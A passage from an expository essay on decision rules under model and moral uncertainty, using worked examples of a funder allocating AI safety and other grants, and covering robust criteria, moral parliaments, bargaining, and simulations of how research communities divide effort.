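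A minor detail can also change each rule's answer. If Broad did one unit of harm when the core is wrong, maximin would rank it last, despite its 40 units in the other two states. Minimax regret can change its answer when somebody offers a grant that the funder would never choose. Suppose a fourth grant does 350 units of good if the core is wrong, nothing if only the details are wrong, and 200 units of harm if the whole account is right. The largest regrets become 350 for Tailored, 340 for Broad, 300 for Contrary and 500 for the fourth grant. The funder now picks Contrary, even though the original three grants haven't changed.

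### A criterion for models used as approximations

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues propose a rule that lies between trusting a model's probabilities and ignoring them. The *Review of Economic Studies* published it in 2025. An option's score is

Score = the minimum, over every probability distribution p, of [average payoff under p + λ × distance from p to the nearest structured model]

Structured models are the ones a person has reasons for, such as a climate model or the funder's 10%, 50% and 40%. Unstructured models are all the other ways of assigning probability to the same states. Nobody has to find them plausible, because they are used to check what happens to an option if the structured models are somewhat wrong. In Orlando's *When Models Are Wrong*, an account of the work from Bocconi University, Simone Cerreia-Vioglio compares them to a safety belt.

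The distance term limits the worst case by penalizing distributions that are far from every structured model. Without it, the minimum would always fall on a distribution that made the worst state certain. The number λ sets the size of the penalty, and a lower λ represents greater fear that the models are wrong.

The usual measure of distance is relative entropy, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, now between p and the structured model. With only one structured model, the minimum has a simple formula:

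Score = −λ ln E[exp(−u/λ)]

Here u is the payoff and E is the average under the structured model. For Tailored at λ = 20, the average of exp(−u/λ) is 0.1 × e^−15 + 0.5 × e^−0.5 + 0.4 × 1, or about 0.703. Its logarithm is −0.352, and multiplying by −20 gives a score of 7.0.

| Grant | λ close to 0 | λ = 20 | λ = 1000 | No fear of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored | 0 | 7.0 | 31.4 | 35 |
| Broad | 10 | 22.6 | 27.9 | 28 |
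| Contrary | 0 | 9.2 | 19.7 | 20 |

With extreme fear, the scores equal the worst payoffs and the rule matches maximin, while with no fear the scores equal the expected values. Broad's score changes much less than Tailored's because Broad does fairly similar amounts of good in all three states. Tailored's score overtakes Broad's at a λ of about 457.

### Objections to the criterion

The most direct complaint is that the criterion is too pessimistic. At λ = 20, Tailored would score only 7.0 even if it did three million units of good in the first state instead of 300. The distribution that produces the minimum gives that state a probability of about one in 23 million, so the size of the payoff there hardly matters, which makes the criterion timid in this case, in Beckstead and Thomas's terms.

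The formula also ranks options exactly as someone would who trusts the 10%, 50% and 40% completely but dislikes risk in a particular way. With one structured model, an outsider who saw only the funder's choices could not tell whether she feared errors in her model or disliked risk. The distinction matters because fear of error is a reasonable motive for a charitable funder, while dislike of risk is harder to defend when the payoffs already measure good done.

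Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues attribute the pessimism about which structured model is right to an assumption they call caution. Under this assumption, a person takes a sure thing over an uncertain option unless the uncertain option is better under every one of her structured models, after allowing for errors in each. They also give a less cautious rule, which scores an option under each structured model, still guarding against errors in that model, and then averages the scores.

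The criterion doesn't determine λ, and the funder's choice depends on it. She can interpret a value of λ by looking at the distribution behind each score. At the crossover value of 457, the whole account has about a 5.5% chance of being right under the distribution behind Tailored's score, down from 10%. If an error of that size seems quite possible to her, she has some reason to set λ lower and choose Broad. At λ = 20, she can ask whether she wants to guard against having overestimated a probability by a factor of more than two million.

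In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, Lanzani (2025) describes a person who becomes more fearful that her models are wrong when they explain past results badly, and less fearful when they explain them well. In the long run, Lanzani wants her to do at least as well as her safest guarantee even if all her models are false, and to have no lasting regret if one of them is true. She achieves both only if she judges the fit as a careful statistician would, allowing for sample size. Maximising ordinary expected value does not achieve both, and neither does keeping a fixed level of fear. If she excuses too many failures, she ends up maximising expected value under the best-fitting models, and if she excuses too few, she ends up planning for the worst case.

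A decision-maker whose fear of having the wrong models depends on how well they fit can also cycle between policies. In Lanzani's example, a central bank runs a conservative monetary policy, its models explain the results well, and its fear fades. It then tries a more aggressive policy, the models fail, and it returns to the conservative one. The funder could judge fit by the account's earlier predictions, such as dates for particular AI capabilities, but their success would be little evidence for the account's claims about loss of control.

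The choice of structured models can matter even more than λ. Suppose a second adviser agrees that the core has a 60% chance but gives the whole account only 5%, and the funder adds this view as a structured model. At λ = 1000, where the funder worries little about errors in either model, Tailored's score falls from 31.4 to 18.6 because the criterion uses the less favourable model. Broad stays at 27.9 and becomes the best choice. Under the less cautious rule, with three times as much weight on the first adviser as on the second, Tailored scores 28.2 and narrowly beats Broad.

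The criterion also ignores any state that the structured models treat as impossible, so it can't protect the funder against a danger she hasn't thought of. Under relative entropy, a distribution that gives such a state positive probability gets an infinite penalty and never affects the score. The funder herself has to add the possibility that Tailored speeds up a dangerous technology. Once she does, the criterion can be very sensitive to it. If she gives it a 1% chance, scales down the probabilities of the other states and puts the harm at 100 units, Tailored's expected value drops only from 35 to 33.65, but its score at λ = 20 drops from 7.0 to −15.6.

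Worst-case rules can also make people go back on their plans. Ellsberg's urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion, shows how. One ticket wins on black or yellow and another on red or yellow. A person who judges each ticket by the worst possible mixture takes the first, because its chance of winning is always two-thirds, while the second's could be as low as one-third. Someone then draws a ball and tells her it is not yellow. Her ticket now wins only on black, which might be impossible, while the other wins only on red, which has at least a one-third chance. She would pay to swap. If the ball had been yellow, both tickets would have won, so she could have known from the start that she would never prefer to keep her ticket once she learned whether the ball was yellow.

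Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues set this problem aside by having the investor in their main example commit to a whole plan at the start. A funder can do something similar with a five-year grant, but will then react more slowly to news. The problem does not arise with a single structured model and a fixed λ, because the choices then match those of someone maximising an ordinary expected utility.

Caution can make learning harder too. Ba cites a 2019 result by Pierpaolo Battigalli and colleagues that people averse to ambiguity are more likely to get stuck in a self-confirming equilibrium. Cautious people often choose the familiar option, and the evidence that would correct a false model tends to come from the options they avoid.

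### Robust satisficing

Another approach is to choose an option that is good enough across as many models as possible, rather than search for the best one. Philosophers call this robust satisficing. *Tough Enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) examines it as the principle behind Robust Decision Making, a planning method from the RAND Corporation.

If the funder counts 10 units as good enough, Broad passes in all three states, Tailored in two and Contrary in one, so she picks Broad. She doesn't need precise credences to do this, or to know whether Tailored's best payoff is 200 or 300. But she does have to choose the standard. If she raises it to 45, Broad fails in every state, and Tailored and Contrary pass in one each.

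Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether the rule depends on hidden probabilities. The tie at 45 units shows why it might. If the funder divides "core wrong" into two states, one in which AI progress stalls and one in which it continues safely, Contrary passes in two states and wins, even though nothing in the world has changed. To avoid this, she needs a view about how much each state should count, which is close to what a probability provides. She could reply that a rough weighting is enough when one option passes in almost every state, as Broad does at the lower standard.

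They also ask why she should settle for good enough. Suppose a new grant did five units more good than Broad in every state. At a standard of 10, the rule would treat the two as equal, yet she has no reason to choose the worse one. She could use the payoffs to break ties, or she could maximise some measure that already rewards robustness, as the misspecification criterion does. A stronger case for satisficing is that fine comparisons take time and may only reflect errors in the estimates.

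### Outcomes nobody has thought of

All these rules start from a list of states. Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *The Challenge of Unawareness for Impartial Altruist Action Guidance*, argues that people who want to do the most good for everyone cannot write such a list, because they have not thought of many of the ways their actions could matter and have only a vague idea of many others. DiGiovanni concludes that an action's expected value is often too imprecise for them to say that the action is better or worse than the alternatives.

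Suppose the effects the funder has not thought of could raise or lower each grant's value by up to 100 units, and she has no basis for a narrower range. Tailored's expected value then lies anywhere between −65 and 135, and Broad's between −72 and 128, so she can conclude very little from Tailored's calculated advantage of seven units. To assume that the unknown effects cancel out, she would need a reason to think the good and bad ones balance, and not knowing what they are does not give her one.

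A better reply depends on how similar the grants are. If both would train researchers in the same field and differ only in topic, many of their unforeseen effects will be the same, and the seven-unit difference could remain. This helps more with a choice between two AI safety projects than with one between Tailored and Contrary, which work through quite different people and institutions. The funder could also judge grants by a narrower goal whose results she can observe, such as whether a safety test finds faults that developers then repair. She could then compare the grants on that goal, but she would no longer be judging which does the most good overall.

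## Merging beliefs or dividing resources between worldviews

Every rule so far combines the funder's models into one ranking of grants. She could instead keep her worldviews separate, give each a share of the budget, and spend each share as someone who fully held that worldview would. In 2022 the AI researcher Richard Ngo made a general case for a similar approach when people lack the time or information to fit their worldviews together. A scientist has this problem when two contradictory frameworks both seem to explain the evidence, as does a person with a strong inside view who also wants to defer partly to friends.

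### Combining credences or combining policies

Ngo compares two methods. In the epistemic approach, a person estimates how accurate each worldview has been, averages the worldviews' credences on each important claim, and acts on the averages. In the policy approach, the person works out what they would do under each worldview and only then combines the plans. They give more weight to worldviews whose recommendations have been useful, and they give each worldview the most influence over the decisions that matter most under it.

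Averaging worldviews too early can lead to a choice that neither supports. Ngo's example is a student deciding whether to apply to MIT. Suppose the effort of applying is worth −1.5 to her. Under one worldview, she has a 90% chance of getting in but attending would be worth −2, so applying is worth −3.3. Under the other, she has a 10% chance and attending would be worth 10, so applying is worth −0.5. If she averages the chances and the values separately, she gets a 50% chance of something worth 4. Applying then seems worth 0.5, although it is a bad idea under both worldviews.

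She can avoid this mistake by averaging the final figures, −3.3 and −0.5, as the funder did with her three states. Ngo accepts this but thinks people usually average claim by claim. He also doubts that final figures are easy to average. Changing the culture might look best under one worldview and technical research under another, with no obvious unit for comparing them. If the worldviews also differ in their values, there may be no correct unit. And if the stakes are enormous under one worldview, that worldview can determine every decision.

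Ngo also objects to using accuracy to measure trust. A person who never believed extreme claims would nearly always be right, but she might miss the few opportunities that matter most. A set of principles can also lead to good results without predicting which ones. Finally, if someone averages everyone's credences, her own opinion will hardly affect what she does, because many other people are as trustworthy as she is. Some defenders of deference accept that consequence, but Ngo thinks people do better in the long run by developing a worldview they understand well.

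### Objections to the policy approach

Policies can be harder to combine than probabilities. If one worldview favours turning left and another favours turning right, any choice looks bad under one of them. Ngo replies that real decisions usually offer more than two options, and that a budget can be shared. He adds that controlling half the money usually has much more than half the value of controlling all of it, which is true only if returns diminish.

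People also have less evidence about the quality of advice than about the accuracy of predictions, since they follow only some of the advice they get. Ngo would still use past predictions to judge the quality of advice. He would care more about whether the predictions were novel and pointed in the right direction than about whether their probabilities were exact, because an overconfident adviser may still rank the options correctly.

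Another difficulty is that a worldview may deserve more influence over some people than others, such as those whose skills are especially valuable under it. Ngo imagines representatives of the worldviews trading influence before they know which world they are in, but leaves the details open. He admits that such negotiations could become very complicated, since good negotiators must understand one another and might make threats. But he thinks simple, good-faith compromises come naturally to people and are enough for a handful of decisions.

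A critic in the comments objected that Ngo had treated worldviews as sealed boxes. The critic argued that in practice each worldview rests on a few claims about how the world works and implies little about anything else, so two worldviews rarely make strong and opposite claims about the same thing. When they do, the critic said, a person should look at why each has worked elsewhere and where it might fail. Until she finds out, she should accept that one of them is wrong here and that she does not know which.

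Ngo agreed that looking inside is better when people can do it. But he had broader worldviews in mind, such as those of an environmentalist and a neoliberal who each expect the details to prove them right, even on subjects they know little about. A funder should try the critic's advice first because it can reduce the number of conflicts she faces, but she will need another way to decide how to spend this year's money on the conflicts that remain.

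### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

Philosophers have proposed more exact rules, mostly for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. A second funder, with $10 million to give away, shows how the rules differ. He has 70% credence in a long-term worldview, under which protecting future generations from catastrophe matters most, and 30% in a present-day worldview, under which helping people alive now matters most. The table shows the value of spending the whole budget on one cause. For now, value is proportional to spending.

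| Cause | Long-term worldview (70%) | Present-day worldview (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 10 | 0 |
| Malaria nets | 0 | 10 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 6 | 6 |

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, define an option's choiceworthiness under a theory as the strength of the reasons for choosing it. Their default rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which uses the expected value formula with moral theories in place of factual models. Under this rule, AI safety scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, pandemic preparedness scores 6 and nets score 3, so AI safety gets all $10 million.

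This calculation assumes that a unit in one column is worth the same as a unit in the other. If a present-day unit is worth two long-term units, pandemic preparedness beats AI safety by 7.8 to 7. If it is worth four, nets beat pandemic preparedness by 12 to 11.4. The funder can't find the right exchange rate by observation, and some philosophers deny that a right rate exists. MacAskill and colleagues depart from their default rule when theories share no scale or only rank the options.

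One way to create a scale is to stretch or shrink each theory's values until they have the same spread. The two columns above already do. But suppose someone proposes a project to speed up AI development, worth −10 under the long-term worldview and 0 under the present-day one. The spread of the long-term values doubles, so rescaling halves them. Pandemic preparedness now scores 3.9 and AI safety 3.5, so the funder moves his whole budget because of an option he would never choose.

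Very large stakes cause a different failure, which philosophers call fanaticism. Suppose the funder's credence in the long-term worldview falls to 1%, but its values are a thousand times larger. AI safety then scores 100 and bed nets score 9.9, so he still gives everything to AI safety even though he is 99% sure of the other worldview. Defenders of the rule reply that ordinary expected value has the same feature. Beckstead and Thomas proved that any rule that avoids this recklessness must have some other defect.

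### Parliaments and bargains

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop an idea that Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006. The funder imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to his credence in it, here 70 and 30. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Even a small group has some chance of winning, so the majority has a reason to offer it concessions.

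Without a deal, AI safety has a 70% chance of getting the whole budget and nets have a 30% chance. That is worth 7 on average to the long-term delegates and 3 to the present-day delegates. Both groups do better if they agree to put 60% of the money into pandemic preparedness and 40% into AI safety, which is worth 7.6 and 3.6 to them respectively. Any deal that gives between half and three-quarters of the budget to pandemic preparedness, and the rest to AI safety, leaves neither group worse off than the lottery would. The voting rule does not determine which of these deals they make.

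To keep an unpopular option from winning by luck, Newberry and Ord have the delegates negotiate as if the lottery would decide the outcome, but then choose the option with the most votes. If the negotiations fail, AI safety therefore gets everything.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, drop the voting and use a standard solution from bargaining theory, due to John Nash. For the funder, it picks the option that maximises

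(gain under the long-term worldview)^0.7 × (gain under the present-day worldview)^0.3

The rule measures each gain from a disagreement point, which is what would happen if the bargainers could not agree. If that point is the worst result available under each worldview, which is 0 for both, the rule puts 25% of the money into AI safety and 75% into pandemic preparedness. The rule needs no common scale, because multiplying all of one worldview's values by a thousand multiplies every option's score by the same factor and leaves the split unchanged.

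In *Wheeling and dealing*, a paper for the Happier Lives Institute, Plant (2022) describes bargaining more informally. The funder imagines a sub-agent for each worldview and gives one $7 million and the other $3 million. The sub-agents can spend their money separately or trade. A worldview with 1% credence controls only 1% of the budget, however high the stakes would be if it were true.

Trade between worldviews matters because simply dividing money between them can waste it. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, give the example of Jane, who has equal credence in a theory that favours creating more happy people and one that opposes creating anyone. If she gives half her savings to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the donations cancel out. Under both theories, funding malaria nets would be better than achieving nothing,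 so the theories' imaginary representatives agree to fund nets.

Kaczmarek and colleagues use the proportional division as the disagreement point. They then look for a better deal using the version of Nash's solution that weights both sides equally. Under this approach, the funder gives 37.5% to AI safety and 62.5% to pandemic preparedness.

| Rule | AI safety | Pandemic preparedness | Nets | Long-term value | Present-day value |
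|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10 | 0 |
| Parliament, with a deal | 25–50% | 50–75% | 0% | 7–8 | 3–4.5 |
| Nash bargaining from the worst results | 25% | 75% | 0% | 7 | 4.5 |
| Bargaining from a proportional division | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| Proportional division without trade | 70% | 0% | 30% | 7 | 3 |

Nets get no funding under any rule that allows trade, although the funder gives 30% credence to a worldview under which they are the best cause. If pandemic preparedness were worth less than 5 under each worldview, the bargainers would ignore it and both bargaining rules would produce the 70–30 division.

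### Where parliaments and bargains fail

The negotiation is imaginary, so no fact settles what would happen if it failed. Even so, the outcome can depend on what the funder assumes would happen, which is called the disagreement point. If the funder measures gains from the worst results available, the proposal to speed up AI development lowers the long-term starting point to −10, and the Nash rule then puts the whole budget into pandemic preparedness. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would prevent this by ignoring any option that is worse than another under one theory and no better under the rest. The same restriction fixes the same problem in the rescaled version of expected choiceworthiness, so the problem gives little reason to prefer one rule over the other. The proportional starting point avoids the problem because neither sub-agent would choose the harmful AI project.

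Considering several decisions together can also change the results. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend $1 million on homeless people or on reducing the risk of extinction. She has equal credence in two theories. Under one, the choice about money matters far more than the choice about killing, and under the other the reverse is true. If she applies bargaining to each decision separately, she should flip a coin for each. If she applies it to both together, she should let the two die and spend the money on extinction risk, so that each decision follows the theory under which it matters more.

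Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against bargaining, because nobody can plan a whole life at once and any smaller grouping of decisions seems arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that a person should consider together all the decisions she can make now. Jenny can easily decide both questions at once. A funder who reviews each programme separately could also decide on them together, and misses possible trades by not doing so.

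Some decisions can't be divided between worldviews. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a person with 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90% in a theory that forbids it. Deciding by lottery would give a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three authors finds that plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive, so they also offer a version in which the person takes whichever option would be most likely to win the lottery.

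If returns are linear, a 70–30 split of the budget is no better under Nash's rule than tossing a weighted coin for all of it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to divide their donations would be equally happy with the coin toss. In 2019 they tentatively preferred at least one version of expected choiceworthiness to Nash's rule, but by 2024, according to Kaczmarek and colleagues, they thought neither approach was clearly better.

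A parliament can also have inconsistent preferences. With three equally credible theories, two-thirds of the delegates can prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect. It can lead someone who makes decisions one at a time into a series of choices that every theory ranks below another available series. Making all the decisions at once would prevent this, but would be too complex to be practical.

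Plant also doubts that bargaining can explain why anyone should study ethics. Each sub-agent is already certain of its own theory, so it cares only whether study would bring it more money. He suggests adding some undecided sub-agents, which seems reasonable but leaves open how many there should be and what they would do in the meantime.

The rival rules' defects are more or less serious depending on what the worldviews disagree about. If two advisers share values and disagree only about when AI will become dangerous, they can measure results in the same units, and the funder can average their estimates. Bargaining is more attractive when they disagree about values. Plant thinks a person could reasonably give up saving one life for a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion. But he thinks it would be a mistake to give up saving one life to convert someone to a religion with a one-in-a-million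 chance of being true, even if converting someone to the true religion were worth a billion lives. Saving a billion lives would certainly be valuable, whereas the conversion is almost certainly worth nothing.

### Diminishing returns

A person can also divide a budget without any bargaining, simply because the first dollars spent on a cause do more good than later ones. Suppose the second funder has only two options, AI safety and nets. He gives a share x to AI safety and maximises

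0.7 × f(x) + 0.3 × f(1 − x)

Here f describes how the value of a cause grows with spending, and it is the same for both causes. If returns diminish, he should stop moving money when another dollar would add the same expected value to either cause.

| Returns | Best ratio, x / (1 − x) | AI safety | Nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, f(x) = x | no limit | 100% | 0% |
| Square root, f(x) = √x | (0.7 / 0.3)² ≈ 5.4 | about 84% | about 16% |
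| Logarithmic, f(x) = ln x | 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.3 | 70% | 30% |

With linear returns, every dollar moved from nets to AI safety raises the total, so he moves them all. With logarithmic returns, he divides the money in exact proportion to his credences. Nash bargaining gives the same 70–30 division even when returns are linear, because it amounts to maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. That logarithm comes from the bargaining rule, not from an assumption about how much good each extra dollar does.

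The difference matters when the stakes are unequal. If everything under the long-term worldview is worth a hundred times more, expected choiceworthiness with logarithmic returns gives AI safety 99.6% of the budget, so one worldview can dominate despite diminishing returns. Under bargaining, the split stays at 70–30.

The best split also depends on how much other people spend. Suppose others already spend $100 million on each cause, and the value of a cause depends on the logarithm of total spending on it. The funder's $10 million is too small to change the returns much, so he should give all of it to AI safety. If others spend only $5 million on each, he should give $9 million to AI safety and $1 million to nets. A donor who divides a small sum between two large causes therefore needs a reason other than diminishing returns.

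### The Moral Parliament Tool

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built the Moral Parliament Tool, which lets people apply these rules to a budget. The user describes each worldview by scoring, from 0 to 1, how much it matters who benefits, whether they are alive yet, what kind of good they receive, and whether a project prevents harm or creates benefits. Each worldview also has an attitude to risk. Each of 19 invented projects has a scale, a breakdown of its benefits, and probabilities of failing, backfiring or doing unusually well. The tool uses these inputs to calculate each project's value under each worldview. The user then sets the number of delegates and chooses a rule.

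The tool's developers used a 2019 survey to model the effective altruism movement. About two-thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of various kinds. Maximising expected choiceworthiness divided the money between shrimp welfare and AI, while ranked-choice voting gave everything to shrimp. Approval voting, Nash bargaining and a "moral marketplace", in which each worldview controls a share of the budget, all spread the money across many causes. Expected choiceworthiness did not pick a single project because the tool assumes diminishing returns by default. The developers say the rules differ in much the same way without that assumption.

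The factual inputs matter as much as the rule. The Cassandra Fund, an invented project, campaigns for laws against existential threats. When the developers made its scale ten times larger, it became a favourite under expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining but not under approval voting. The developers also found it hard to agree on the scores, and warn that theories based on duties and permissions may not fit a system that gives every project a value. The tool can show users which assumptions drive a result, but users still have to defend those assumptions.

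### Chappell's case for dividing resources

Chappell (2026), in *The train to crazy town*, argues for dividing resources between worldviews because people make mistakes. The title refers to following abstract moral arguments to ever stranger conclusions. Under expected choiceworthiness, one person weighs everything and may then put all the money in one place. Chappell thinks this might suit an ideal reasoner but is too risky for anyone else, and that it is safer to give each credible worldview a share and let an imagined sub-agent spend it. If a worldview should not have been on the list, only its share is wasted.

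Ignoring unusual worldviews is risky too, since conventional opinion once accepted slavery. Chappell thinks a person needs very strong evidence to dismiss a cause that would matter enormously if the arguments for it were right. He admits that dividing resources by credibility alone is somewhat arbitrary, but he is not sure how to account for the stakes without letting one worldview dominate again.

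This is a good argument for limiting how much depends on any one calculation, but a weaker one for dividing resources in proportion to credences, because a fixed cap on any single cause would also limit the damage. Chappell allows that an individual might put everything into one neglected cause to balance what the rest of society funds, much as a scientist might pursue an unpopular theory because most colleagues are working on another.

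In the comments, one reader objected that maximising expected choiceworthiness already leads to diversification, because each cause becomes less cost-effective as spending on it grows. The reader suggested that carefully modelling this decline might give a more principled division than the one large funders use now. Another reader replied that nearly everyone in effective altruism spends too little for returns to diminish noticeably. The first asked why grantmakers who care about impact support so many projects even within one field. The second answered that donors' behaviour does not show what they ought to do, and that diversification is good but needs a different justification.

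The first reader also used Chappell's point about neglected causes to argue that a large funder might do more to balance society's spending by concentrating its own, since even a billion dollars a year is only about 0.001% of the world's economic output. He wanted more money for research that would reduce the uncertainty, such as work on which animals are sentient and how to compare welfare across species.

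A third reader asked how many sub-agents an easily distracted person should have. Chappell suggested adding one only when a deep principle is at stake, and letting similar causes compete within a single share. Under a proportional rule, splitting a worldview into two near-copies would not change their combined share, so the main drawback of a longer list of worldviews is the time needed to understand each one well enough to spend its money sensibly.

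## Simulated research communities and the case for pursuing a theory you doubt

A funder can spread money over several worldviews, but a researcher usually has to choose one line of work for years at a time. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan argued that scientists can reasonably pursue a theory without accepting it. Roughly, he thought they should accept the theory that has solved the most important problems so far, but may pursue one that has recently been making faster progress. A young theory can therefore be worth working on even if the researcher gives it only a 20% chance of being right.

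In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) doubts that this distinction is enough. Someone who works alone and wants true beliefs should also pursue the theory she thinks most likely, because building on a probable falsehood will probably produce more falsehoods. In Kitcher's view, pursuing a less likely theory makes sense only when others are already working on the likelier one.

### Dividing researchers between two methods

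Kitcher imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build physical models. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to work. If n people use a method, its chance of success is

p(n) = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited workers, and k measures how quickly extra workers help. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two methods' chances.

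For illustration, take 20 chemists, a k of 0.2, and a p of 60% for crystallography and 30% for model-building.

| How the chemists choose | Crystallography | Model-building | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the likelier method | 20 | 0 | 58.9% |
| A planner picks the best division | 12 | 8 | 78.5% |
| Everyone competes for a prize | 15 | 5 | 76.0% |

The twentieth crystallographer adds only 0.2 percentage points to the community's chance of success, while the first model-builder adds 5.4. The eight model-builders in the best division are right to doubt their method, but the community is more likely to succeed because they use it. Dividing the work doesn't help if the community is too small, so if there were only three chemists, all of them should use crystallography.

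Kitcher's model of choosing between two rival theories gives less support to pursuing unlikely theories. Suppose the community gains 10 units if everyone works on the true theory and loses 10 if everyone works on the false one. If it divides its researchers to give both theories a fair trial, it gains 8 if the trial settles the question and nothing otherwise. If a true theory has a 90% chance of overcoming its current problems, dividing the researchers has an expected value of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Putting everyone on the leading theory has an expected value of 2 if that theory has a 60% chance of being true, but 9 if it has a 95% chance. With these figures, the community should stop dividing its effort once the leading theory's chance of being true exceeds 86%.

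Kitcher's example has two theories with nearly equal support, so this model gives a researcher less reason to pursue a theory they consider 5% likely to be true than one they consider 40% likely. But the comparison assumes that each theory needs a sizeable group to get a fair trial, so it does not cover one or two people working on an unlikely idea with few resources.

### Credit as an incentive

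Without a planner, researchers need some other reason to use the method less likely to succeed. Suppose whoever finds the molecule's structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. If all 20 chemists use crystallography, each has a 2.9% chance of the prize. A chemist who is the only one to switch to model-building has a 5.4% chance, because she has no competitors using that method. Others follow until 15 people use crystallography and five build models, when nobody can improve their chances by switching. As a group, chemists who care only about the prize are therefore more likely to find the structure than chemists who each choose the method more likely to succeed.

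The prize can fail to divide researchers between methods if a method needs a critical mass. Kitcher also considers an S-shaped curve, on which the first few workers achieve little. Suppose each method reaches its full potential with eight workers. A chemist who left crystallography by herself would cut her chance of the prize from 3.0% to 1.3%, so everyone stays. The community's chance of success remains at 60%, although an even split would give 90%. The head of a laboratory could solve this by moving four people to the other method at once. Each would have a 3.75% chance of the prize, and other chemists would then have a reason to join them.

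Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), uses similar reasoning to explain why the first person to make a discovery gets the credit, while rivals close behind get little or nothing. He treats this rule as a way to distribute effort among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. Researchers weigh a programme's chance of success against the credit they could expect from it, so they do not all join the most promising one.

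Both models assume that researchers know roughly how promising each programme is and how many people are working on it. A chemist who knows only crystallographers might not realise that model-building is short of people. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a summary of his research, Michael Weisberg reports that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions and got qualitatively different behaviour. They concluded that the models do not establish that the priority rule produces the best division of labour. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) adds that Strevens's defence depends on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate. If the first result is wrong, a system that gives little credit for checking it may leave the error uncorrected.

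### How a community can lose a good option

In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living there, and concluded that earlier sightings were contamination. This looked like the best evidence, so for more than 20 years most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause peptic ulcers and concentrated on stomach acid. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the responsible bacterium poorly. Robin Warren saw the bacterium in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for showing that it is the main cause of the disease.

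The philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, gives a small example of how this can happen. Four medical researchers must choose between an established treatment and a new one. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two who favour it test it, and both get discouraging results. Each result has a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse.

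All four researchers hear both results and update. Even the most optimistic researcher's confidence falls from 66% to 46%, so nobody tests the new treatment again. If it is in fact better, the chance of losing it this way is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had heard only her own result, her confidence would have fallen to 56% and she would have run another test.

Zollman's simulations repeat this process over many rounds:

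1. Each researcher starts with a random credence that the new treatment is better.
2. She uses whichever treatment she currently thinks is better on a batch of patients.
3. She sees her own results and those of her contacts, and updates her credence by Bayes's rule.
4. The run ends when everyone uses the old treatment, or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

Everyone already knows how well the old treatment works, so using it provides no evidence about the new one. Once the last person stops testing the new treatment, the community cannot correct its mistake.

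Zollman compared a circle, in which each researcher has two contacts, with a complete network, in which everyone sees every result. In 10,000 simulated runs at each network size, researchers in the circle found the better treatment more often but took longer. Among all possible six-person networks, success rates ranged from about 80% to 90%, and networks with fewer links tended to do better. When only one person was still testing the new treatment, the chance that nobody would test it in the next round was almost three times as high in the complete six-person network as in the most reliable one.

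Stubbornness can also keep researchers testing an option they would otherwise abandon. In a 2010 version of the simulations, Zollman gave researchers starting opinions that worked like records of imaginary past trials. When these records contained at most four successes and four failures for each treatment, one round of 1,000 real trials could easily outweigh them, and the complete network did worst. When the limit was about 3,000 of each, the networks did about equally well. When researchers were even more stubborn, the complete network did best, because they kept testing both treatments long enough to collect good evidence and then shared it.

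Stubborn researchers in the circle often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. Zollman therefore recommended "transient diversity", which lasts long enough for a community to test its options properly and then ends.

### How far the simulations apply

In Zollman's main simulations, the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. An ordinary statistical test would need about two million trials to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports reruns of the simulations with larger differences, other batch sizes and more researchers. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the circle's advantage fell below 2% when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%.

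Larger communities also had less to gain from limiting communication. In communities of 100 with Zollman's original success rates, researchers found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs in the complete network and 100% in the circle. But they took an average of 20 rounds in the complete network and 1,977 in the circle. Smaller batches of data increased the circle's advantage because misleading results were more common. Fewer links help only when the options are hard to tell apart and researchers have little data.

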